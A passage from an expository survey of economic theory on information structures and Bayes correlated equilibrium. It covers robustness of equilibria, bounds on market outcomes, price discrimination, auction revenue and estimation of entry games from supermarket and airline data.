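To prove the converse, they take any two structures P and P′ that are not close and construct a game that separates them. Each player reports his beliefs up to some order, with payoffs that reward accuracy, and also chooses 0 or 1. A player whose report fits only P does best by choosing 1. Any other player wants to choose 1 if he thinks there is more than a small chance that another player will. Under P, the choice of 1 spreads from type to type, as staying out did in the email game. Under P′, nobody makes a report that fits only P, so everyone can choose 0. The reports are necessary because payoffs may depend only on the state. Monderer and Samet,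 and later Kajii and Morris, let payoffs depend on types, so they could make an action dominant for chosen types directly.

### Simple structures

Bergemann and colleagues call a structure simple if it is finite and no two types of the same player have the same first-order belief. They prove that every structure has simple structures arbitrarily close to it. In *Topologies on types*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris had reached a different conclusion for single types. They called two types close if they have nearly the same ICR actions in every game, and found that every type can be approximated by finite types, but not always by finite types from a common prior. The results are compatible because Bergemann and colleagues consider only structures with a common prior and can neglect unlikely types.

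Simple structures can even imitate correlating devices. Take the matching signs and the game with α and β, in which actions should match in state 1 and differ in state 2. Both signs leave a player's belief at 1/2, so the structure isn't simple. Now shift a little probability from one pair of matching signs to the other:

| Signs of players 1 and 2 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0.26 | 0 |
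| +, − | 0 | 0.25 |
| −, + | 0 | 0.25 |
| −, − | 0.24 | 0 |

A player now gives state 1 probability 0.51 after + and 0.49 after −, so the structure is simple. It is still close to the null structure, because everyone's beliefs are near 1/2 at every order. But it has an ordinary Bayes Nash equilibrium in which the players always coordinate correctly. In general, if there are at least two payoff states, every BIBCE is close to an approximate Bayes Nash equilibrium of some nearby simple structure.

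This is useful for a designer who chooses the players' information. Bergemann and colleagues claim that if every action profile is a strict equilibrium in some state, the designer can consider only simple structures, and will get the same result whether he evaluates them by their Bayes Nash equilibria or by their BIBCE. They apply this both to designers who expect the best equilibrium and to those who expect the worst.

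The claim about the two kinds of equilibrium is correct for the best equilibrium but not for the worst. Suppose a designer wants the players in the game above to earn as little as possible. If he tells them nothing, they earn 1/2 in every Bayes Nash equilibrium. But every information structure has a BIBCE in which they always coordinate and earn 1. A designer who expects the BIBCE that is worst for him therefore expects them to earn 1 whatever he does, while one who expects the worst Bayes Nash equilibrium can keep their payoff at 1/2. The proof assumes that additional equilibria never hurt the designer, which is true only if he expects a favourable one. A pessimistic designer who can't rule out correlating signals, and so judges structures by their BIBCE, can still rely on simple structures, at least in games with payoffs rich enough for exact BIBCE outcomes to vary continuously.

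### Which equilibria survive

Morris and Ui extend Kajii and Morris's question to the case where the analyst's model already has incomplete information. The analyst knows the players' belief hierarchies approximately but doesn't know what correlating signals they see. A belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium (BIBCE) of the analyst's model is robust if every game close to the model in this sense has a BIBCE close to the original one.

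Their example is again the game with α and β, and in the analyst's model the players have no information about the state. In a nearby game, a number n is 0 with probability 1/100, and each further number is 99/100 as likely as the one before. The state is 1 if n is odd and 2 if n is even and positive. If n is 0, the game is in a third state, where α is best for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and player 2 wants to choose a different action from player 1. Player 1 learns only which of the groups {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains n, and player 2 learns only which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, … does.

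If n is 0, player 1 chooses α. In the group {0, 1}, player 2 thinks that n is 0 with probability 100/199, so he chooses β in order to differ. In the group {1, 2}, player 1 thinks with the same probability that n is 1, so he matches player 2's β. Continuing in this way determines every action:

| n | State | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Third state | α | β |
| 1 | State 1 | β | β |
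| 2 | State 2 | β | α |
| 3 | State 1 | α | α |
| 4 | State 2 | α | β |

The pattern for 1 to 4 then repeats. Nearly always, each player thinks that states 1 and 2 are about equally likely, as in the analyst's model, yet the players always coordinate correctly and earn 1. No Bayes Nash equilibrium of the analyst's model comes close to this outcome, but one BIBCE does. In it, the players choose each of the two correct action pairs with probability 1/2 in each state.

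Morris and Ui's main theorem is that in a game with a potential, a function that tracks every player's gain from switching actions, the set of BIBCE with the highest expected potential is robust. In the example, the players' common payoff is a potential, and only one BIBCE reaches its highest value, 1. If player 1 chooses α with probability r, player 2 has to choose α with probability r in state 1 and 1 − r in state 2 for the payoff to be 1. Belief-invariance requires these two probabilities to be equal, so r is 1/2.

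Many games have no potential, so the theorem uses a generalised potential, which assigns a number to each combination of the players' action sets instead of each combination of single actions. A belief-invariant device recommends a set of actions to each player. If the device maximises the expected generalised potential, there is a BIBCE in which each player chooses from his recommended set, and the set of all such BIBCE is robust.

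Correlation matters less in supermodular games, which are games with strategic complementarities. If such a game has a potential and exactly one Bayes Nash equilibrium maximises it, that equilibrium is robust.

The investment game is of this kind. Its potential is −1 for each player who invests, plus the return x if both invest and the state is good. In the noisy structure, if the players invest after g but not after b, the expected potential is 9x/64 − 2 × 24/64 = (9x − 48)/64, compared with 0 if nobody invests. With the usual return of 3, never investing has the highest potential and is robust. Investing only after g has the highest potential only if x is above 16/3 (and not so high that the players should invest after b too).

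Investing after g is already an equilibrium when x is 8/3, but x has to be twice that for investment to withstand small doubts. Similarly, both players in the email game could invest under common knowledge if the return was above 1, but it had to be about 2 for investment to survive the messages.

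## Bounds on markets and auctions, and estimation from data

An analyst who doesn't trust any single information structure, even as an approximation, can allow for all of them by using Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE). Economists have used it to find bounds on profits, prices and auction revenue. They have also used it to infer which payoffs could have led to the behaviour they observe.

### Responding to the average action

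In their 2013 article, Bergemann and Morris study a game with a very large number of players (formally, a continuum). Each player chooses a number aᵢ, and his best response is

aᵢ = r E[A] + s E[θ] + k,

where A is the average action, θ is a state with a normal distribution, and E is the player's expectation given what he knows. If r is positive, he wants to move with the others, and if it is negative, he wants to move against them. In either case r is below 1.

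Suppose many small producers each pay aᵢ²/2 to produce aᵢ units. The price is sθ + rA + k, where θ is the strength of demand, A is total output, and r is negative because higher output lowers the price. A producer does best by setting his output equal to the price he expects.

Player i's error is the difference between aᵢ and rA + sθ + k, the action he would have chosen if he had known A and θ. In a BCE, his error must be zero on average given everything he knows, including his recommended action. So the error has mean zero and is uncorrelated with anything he knows.

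The first fact determines the average action. The mean of aᵢ is the same as the mean of A, so

E[a] = (k + s E[θ]) / (1 − r),

whatever the players' information. If producers learn more about demand, their output varies more, but its mean stays the same.

The second fact determines how much actions vary. Write σ for a standard deviation and ρ for a correlation, and let a and a′ be the actions of two different players. With so many players, a player's action has the same covariance with the average as with any one other player's action. Since his error is uncorrelated with his own action,

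σ(a)² = r ρ(a, a′) σ(a)² + s ρ(a, θ) σ(a) σ(θ),

and dividing by σ(a) gives

σ(a) = s ρ(a, θ) σ(θ) / (1 − r ρ(a, a′)).

There is also a restriction on the two correlations. The average action has variance ρ(a, a′) σ(a)², so ρ(a, θ) equals ρ(A, θ) times the square root of ρ(a, a′). Because ρ(A, θ) can't exceed 1 in size,

ρ(a, θ)² ≤ ρ(a, a′).

If every player's action is closely correlated with the state, the players' actions must also be closely correlated with each other. Bergemann and Morris prove that these conditions are sufficient as well if ρ(a, θ) has the same sign as s. Each pair of correlations that meets them arises in equilibrium under some information structure in which every player sees one private and one public signal, each equal to θ plus normal noise.

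Let r = 1/2 and s = σ(θ) = 1, and suppose that ρ(a, a′) = 0.5 and ρ(a, θ) = 0.6. The restriction holds because 0.6² = 0.36 is less than 0.5, and the standard deviation of actions is 0.6 / (1 − 0.25) = 0.8. The signals that produce this outcome have noise with standard deviations of 1.34 (private) and 5.08 (public).

In this game, the standard deviation of actions can be anything from 0, if nobody learns anything, to 2, if everybody learns the state. The analyst can narrow this range if he knows that the players see at least certain signals, because a player's error must then be uncorrelated with those signals too. For instance, the outcome in the last paragraph is impossible if the players see a public signal whose noise is below 5.08 or private signals whose noise is below 1.34. If a known signal has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the equilibrium formulas in the article give these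 ranges:

| Signals the players are known to see | Standard deviation of actions |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 2 |
| Private | 0.94 to 2 |
| Public | 1.41 to 2 |
| Both | 1.50 to 2 |

The public signal narrows the range more because players who want to coordinate respond strongly to information they know the others have seen.

### Should competing firms share what they know?

The standard deviation of output also determines the producers' profit. A producer who sets his output equal to the expected price earns aᵢ²/2 on average, so his expected profit is (E[a]² + σ(a)²)/2. Information can't change E[a], so producers profit most from the information that makes their output vary most. Knowing more about demand helps a producer adjust his output, but if the others know the same thing, they all expand together and the price falls.

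Richard Clarke concluded in 1983 that competing firms unsure about a common level of demand should never pool their information through a trade association. Later papers found that pooling all of it can be best if marginal costs rise steeply enough. All this work assumed that the association reports the same figures to every firm.

Bergemann and Morris drop that assumption. If r is at least −1, full disclosure is still best. (In this case price responds little to quantity, though they describe it as demand being insensitive to price.) If r is below −1, profit is highest when ρ(a, a′) = −1/r and the producers' outputs are related only through the state. The association can achieve this by giving each producer a separate noisy version of the pooled information, if the producers' original signals are not too accurate.

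For example, suppose that r = −4, s = σ(θ) = 1, and the noise in each producer's own signal has a variance of 9. The standard deviation of output is 0.226 if the producers share nothing and 0.2 if they share everything, so if these are the only options, they should share nothing, as Clarke found. With noisy private reports, it can reach 0.25. But if the noise in their own signals has a variance of 3 or less, their outputs are already at least as correlated as they would like, and they should share nothing.

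### What a seller can do with data about buyers

A BCE can also have a single player. Suppose a monopolist with no costs faces many buyers, each of whom wants one unit. A third of them value it at 1, a third at 2 and a third at 3. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, he chooses 2, sells to two thirds of the buyers and earns 4/3 per buyer in the market. The buyers who value the good at 3 gain 1 each, so consumer surplus averages 1/3 per buyer. If everyone bought, the total gain would be 2 per buyer.

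If the seller now learns something about each buyer, he can charge different groups different prices. His profit can't fall below 4/3, because he could ignore the data, and consumer surplus can't fall below 0, because buyers can refuse to buy. Profit and consumer surplus can't add up to more than 2. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (2015), Bergemann, Brooks and Morris prove that there are no other limits, whatever the distribution of values. In this example, consumer surplus can therefore be anything from 0 to 2/3.

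The segments below show how the buyers can get 2/3 while the seller earns no more than before:

| Share of all buyers | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Best prices for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 or 3 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A price of 2 is optimal in every segment, so the seller earns 4/3, the same as he would by charging 2 everywhere. If he charges the lowest optimal price in each segment, everyone buys and the buyers get the remaining 2/3. If he charges the highest, he still earns 4/3, but the buyers get nothing. With perfect information about each buyer, he earns 2 and the buyers again get nothing. Mixtures of these three cases give every other possible division.

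The same construction works for any finite list of values. The first segment contains buyers of every value, in proportions that make the seller indifferent between charging any of those values, and is enlarged until some value runs out. The next segment is built the same way from the remaining buyers, and so on. Removing a segment lowers revenue by the same amount at every price still in use, so the original best price remains best for the remaining buyers. Some of them must value the good at exactly that price, since otherwise the seller could raise it without losing a sale. Every segment therefore includes buyers with that value.

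A regulator can learn from the result that data about buyers can help or hurt them, but not which will happen. A seller who can choose his data will want to know each buyer's value. The result also assumes that he sells a fixed product. In *Screening and Segmenting*, Heumann, Bergemann and Wang let the seller adjust quality as well as price, and they find conditions under which any segmentation harms consumers.

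### The least an auction can raise

In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid. Suppose that two bidders compete for an object worth the same amount v to both, such as the oil under a tract, and that v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If both know v, both bid v, and the seller gets 1/2 on average. He can't get more than that on average, because the bidders would lose money.

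Brooks, Du and Haberman (2024), in *Robust Predictions with Bounded Information*, describe the information that minimizes the seller's revenue, which Bergemann, Brooks and Morris found in 2017. The bidders get independent signals from the same distribution, and the higher signal equals v. Each bidder bids as if his signal were his private value for the object.

With two bidders and a uniform v, each signal is below x with probability √x, since v is below x only when both signals are. A bidder with signal x then bids x/3, so the winning bid is v/3 and the seller gets 1/6 on average. Bids can stay this low because no bidder gains by changing his bid. If he lowers it, he loses some auctions that he would have been glad to win. If he raises it, the gain from winning more often exactly offsets the higher price, so he is indifferent between his bid and any higher one up to 1/3.

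Bids can't be lower still, because a bidder could then gain by raising all his bids below some b to just above b. This changes the outcome only when the winning bid β was below b. The loser would win the object and gain v − b, and the winner would pay b − β more than before. In equilibrium neither bidder can gain from this change, so the average of v + β over these cases must be at most 2b. Revenue is lowest if the lowest bids go with the lowest values. If the winning bid is a fraction c of the value and b = cx, these cases are the values below x, where v + β averages x/2 + cx/2. This must be at most 2cx, so c must be at least 1/3.

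The seller can therefore count on a third of the object's average value without knowing anything about the bidders' information, as long as the bidders share a prior and play an equilibrium. The bound is useful to a seller who worries that the bidders know more than he does, but the range of possible revenue is still wide, from 1/6 to 1/2.

### Which payoffs fit the data?

An economist often observes actions and wants to learn about payoffs. Suppose that, in the game with linear best responses, he has observed the state and the players' actions many times and found the moments used above: σ(θ) = 1, σ(a) = 0.8, ρ(a, a′) = 0.5 and ρ(a, θ) = 0.6. He wants to know r, s and k.

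If he knew the precision of the players' signals, he could work out all three. If he doesn't, he has two equations, one for the mean and one for the standard deviation, and three unknowns. He can choose any r below 1, set s = (4/3)(1 − r/2), and choose k to match the mean. Here are three of the possibilities:

| r | s | Noise in private signals | Noise in public signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.34 | 5.08 |
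| 0 | 4/3 | 1.51 | 2.85 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.74 |

So we can't tell from the data whether the players want to move together, ignore each other or move apart. Bergemann and Morris prove in general that the sign of s is identified, because it is the sign of ρ(a, θ), but the sign of r is not. This is because actions may follow the state weakly either because the players don't care much about it or because they don't know much about it. The data do limit s/(1 − r), which is the effect the state would have on actions if everybody knew it. In the example, this must be above 2/3.

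Knowing the minimum information that the players have can be enough to determine the sign of r. As r falls, the public signal needed to explain the data becomes more precise and the private signals less precise. The economist can conclude that r is negative if he knows that the players see a public signal with noise below 2.85, and that r is positive if he knows that their private signals have noise below 1.51.

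### Supermarkets and shopping malls

Economists who study market entry face the same problem. Suppose two firms decide whether to open a store. Firm i earns εᵢ if it enters alone and εᵢ − 1/2 if the other firm enters too, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. If each firm knows only its own ε, it enters when ε is above 1/5. Each firm then enters with probability 2/5, and both enter with probability 4/25.

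An economist might instead assume that the firms know both numbers. In his model, both firms enter only if both can make money as competitors (leaving aside mixed strategies). If competition lowers a firm's profit by d, this happens with probability ((1 − d)/2)², which equals 4/25 when d = 1/5. He would therefore estimate the effect of competition at 1/5, when it is really 1/2. He takes every market with two stores as evidence that two stores can be profitable there, although some of the firms entered only because they didn't expect a rival.

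Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, avoid this bias by assuming only that each firm knows at least its own profit shock, the part of its profit that the economist can't observe. They keep every set of payoff parameters for which the observed frequencies of entry could come from a BCE. For each candidate set of parameters, the possible BCE frequencies form a convex set, so they can test it with a single optimisation problem. They need no assumption about which equilibrium the firms play.

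Magnolfi and Roncoroni apply the method to 484 local grocery markets in northern and central Italy in 2013. The players are three groups of firms: cooperatives, independent Italian chains and French multinationals. Each group either has at least one large supermarket in a market or has none. They want to know whether big shopping malls, which contain a grocery store of their own, drive local supermarkets out.

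If they assume that the firms know each other's profits, they find that malls reduce the profits of two of the three groups and that the groups have fairly mild effects on each other. With the weaker assumption, they can't tell whether malls help or hurt any group, and they can't rule out much stronger competition between the groups. A third version assumes that each firm knows only its own shock and that the shocks are independent. The estimated competitive effects are then close to zero or even positive, which makes little economic sense.

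Magnolfi and Roncoroni show why the difference matters for policy by asking what would happen if the mall disappeared from the eight small markets that have a mall but no supermarket. The model in which firms know everything predicts a substantial rise in the highest probability that at least two groups would enter. Under the weaker assumption, that probability may or may not rise. A regulator who relied on the first model would therefore be much more confident than the data justify, although the exercise covers only eight markets.

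When making this kind of prediction, the analyst must also decide whether the firms' information may change along with the market. If removing a mall doesn't affect what the firms know, allowing for every information structure in the new situation makes the prediction wider than necessary. In 2019, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proposed treating the old and new situations as a single game. Each firm uses the same information to choose an action for each situation, and the actions for the old situation must reproduce the data. Magnolfi and Roncoroni use this method for some of their predictions and find that it can narrow them.

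### Firms that decide again and again

Entry decisions usually have lasting effects. A firm pays a cost to enter, earns profits while it stays, and may recover some of its investment when it leaves. Koh extends the method to dynamic games of this kind, in which everyone sees the public state, such as which firms were active last year.

Koh defines a Markov correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator's advice depends on the public state, this year's profit shocks and the firms' signals. Each firm must be willing to follow the advice, counting both this year's profit and the value of its future position. Koh shows that these equilibria give exactly the outcomes that can occur in Markov perfect equilibria (in which strategies depend only on the current public state and signal) when firms may see extra signals. He holds the value of the future fixed, which turns each year's decision into a one-stage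 game, and then applies the theorem of Bergemann and Morris. This works because the shocks in one year are not directly linked to the shocks in the next. If they were, firms would have to use the whole history to work out what their rivals know.

Finding such an equilibrium is no longer a linear programme, because players' expected future payoffs depend on the advice the mediator will give later. The unknowns therefore multiply each other, and the set of equilibria need not be convex. Koh proposes using general optimisation software to solve for the payoffs and the equilibrium at the same time. He tests this only on numerical examples, so we don't yet know how wide the sets would be for a real industry.

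### Testing what airlines know

Weaker assumptions about information give wider sets, so it would help to know which assumptions the data reject. Han and colleagues test whether players have at least as much information as some baseline structure provides. If they do, their behaviour must be a BCE outcome for that baseline, and a richer baseline is easier to reject. The test measures how far the observed frequencies lie from the nearest BCE frequencies and rejects the baseline if the distance is greater than sampling error could explain.

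Han and colleagues use ticket data for the first quarter of 2019 on 1,810 American air routes with a major airline's hub at one or both ends. The players are the hub airline, the other major airlines and the smaller carriers, and each decides whether to serve the route. The paper asks whether hubs, which are known to reduce costs and attract passengers, also give an airline better information. As a baseline, they assume that the hub airline knows every player's profit shock, while the others know only their own.

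They divide the routes into 16 types. They reject the baseline for two types with a strict correction for multiple testing, and for seven with Holm's procedure, which protects equally well against false rejections but is better at finding true ones. All the rejections are in large markets or markets where the hub airline has a strong presence. This suggests that hub airlines know less about their rivals than the baseline assumes, although a wrong model of profits could also cause a rejection.

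For the other nine types, the baseline may be right, or the data may be too thin to show that it is wrong. An economist who assumed the baseline for those routes would get narrower predictions, but would be relying on an assumption accepted only because the test did not reject it.

### Are the sets too wide to be useful?

In the supermarket application, the economist cannot tell whether malls matter, and critics can cite this against these methods. The width of the estimated set depends partly on the data. If a firm's costs in some markets are so high that it never enters, its rival's information about it doesn't matter there, and the rival's choices directly reveal the rival's own payoffs. In simulations, Magnolfi and Roncoroni changed the values of the characteristics that affect only one firm's profit from −1, 0 and 1 to −3, 0 and 3, and the ranges for the competitive effects shrank by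 a factor of about five to seven.

*Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2021) uses a stricter solution concept than BCE for markets where firms can see each other's decisions and still change their own. It requires that no firm wants to change its decision after seeing those of its rivals. The 2022 version finds that the resulting set of payoffs is never wider than the BCE set and may be narrower. The method only suits markets that have settled down, so a store that opened by mistake and can't easily close would violate its assumption.

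The more basic complaint is that BCE sets a minimum on what players know but no maximum, so the extra signals may reveal even the state and everything the other players know. In an oil auction, for example, the bounds allow for companies that know exactly how much oil lies under a tract before they drill, which is unrealistic.

Setting an upper limit is harder because of incentives. In the game where two players should match their actions in one state and choose different actions in the other, suppose the analyst is sure that the players see the matching signs and nothing else. One plan is for both to choose α after + and β after −, except that player 1 sometimes chooses β after +. The plan is a BCE because a player who knew only his recommended action would follow it, and the players' signs are enough to carry it out. But player 1 sees his sign and would do better by always choosing α after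 +. The plan is therefore not an equilibrium, so the analyst can't find the equilibria just by deleting the BCE that the players' information makes impossible.

Brooks and colleagues find exactly which limits avoid this problem, and call a set of information structures that does so "individual garbling complete". A set qualifies, for example, if it contains every structure that the players could get from any structure in it by each adding noise to their own signal. The equilibrium outcomes in any game are then the BCE that some structure in the set makes feasible.

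A convenient limit of this kind caps how much the players' actions can jointly depend on the state. For each combination of actions and state, the measure takes the absolute difference between its probability and the probability it would have if actions and state were independent, and then sums these differences. The sum is zero if the players know nothing about the state, and adding noise to their signals can't raise it. These conditions can be written as linear inequalities, so finding the largest or smallest probability of some outcome is still a linear programme.

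In one of their examples, two players each choose whether to attack, and the state is good or bad with equal probability. If both attack, each gets 1/4 in the good state and −7/4 in the bad one. A player who knows nothing about the state never attacks. With no cap on information, the highest probability that both attack is 4/7, reached when they always attack in the good state and attack with probability 1/7 in the bad state. This outcome scores 6/7 on the measure, while revealing the state to both players scores 1. If the cap is below 6/7, the highest probability of an attack falls in proportion, so a cap of 3/7 gives 2/7.

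The cap can also change which action to expect. Suppose the players can attack at half strength, which does less damage if the state is bad. With the right information, both can attack at half strength with probability 2/3, and the score is only 2/3 because they need less persuading. A planner who values a half attack at more than two thirds of a full one should therefore move towards half attacks as the cap tightens.

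In games where payoffs are linear in the state, the extreme outcomes under the cap are the same as those without a cap for a less spread-out distribution of the state. In the auction, the information that is worst for the seller has the same form as before, except that the higher signal equals the bidders' best estimate of the value rather than the value itself. Suppose that this estimate is uniform between 1/4 and 3/4, while the value is still uniform between 0 and 1. Bids then start at 1/4 instead of 0, and the lowest average revenue is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, twice what it was without the cap. The seller gets this better guarantee only if he can say how much the bidders might know and justify that cap, which the data on bids may not let him do.
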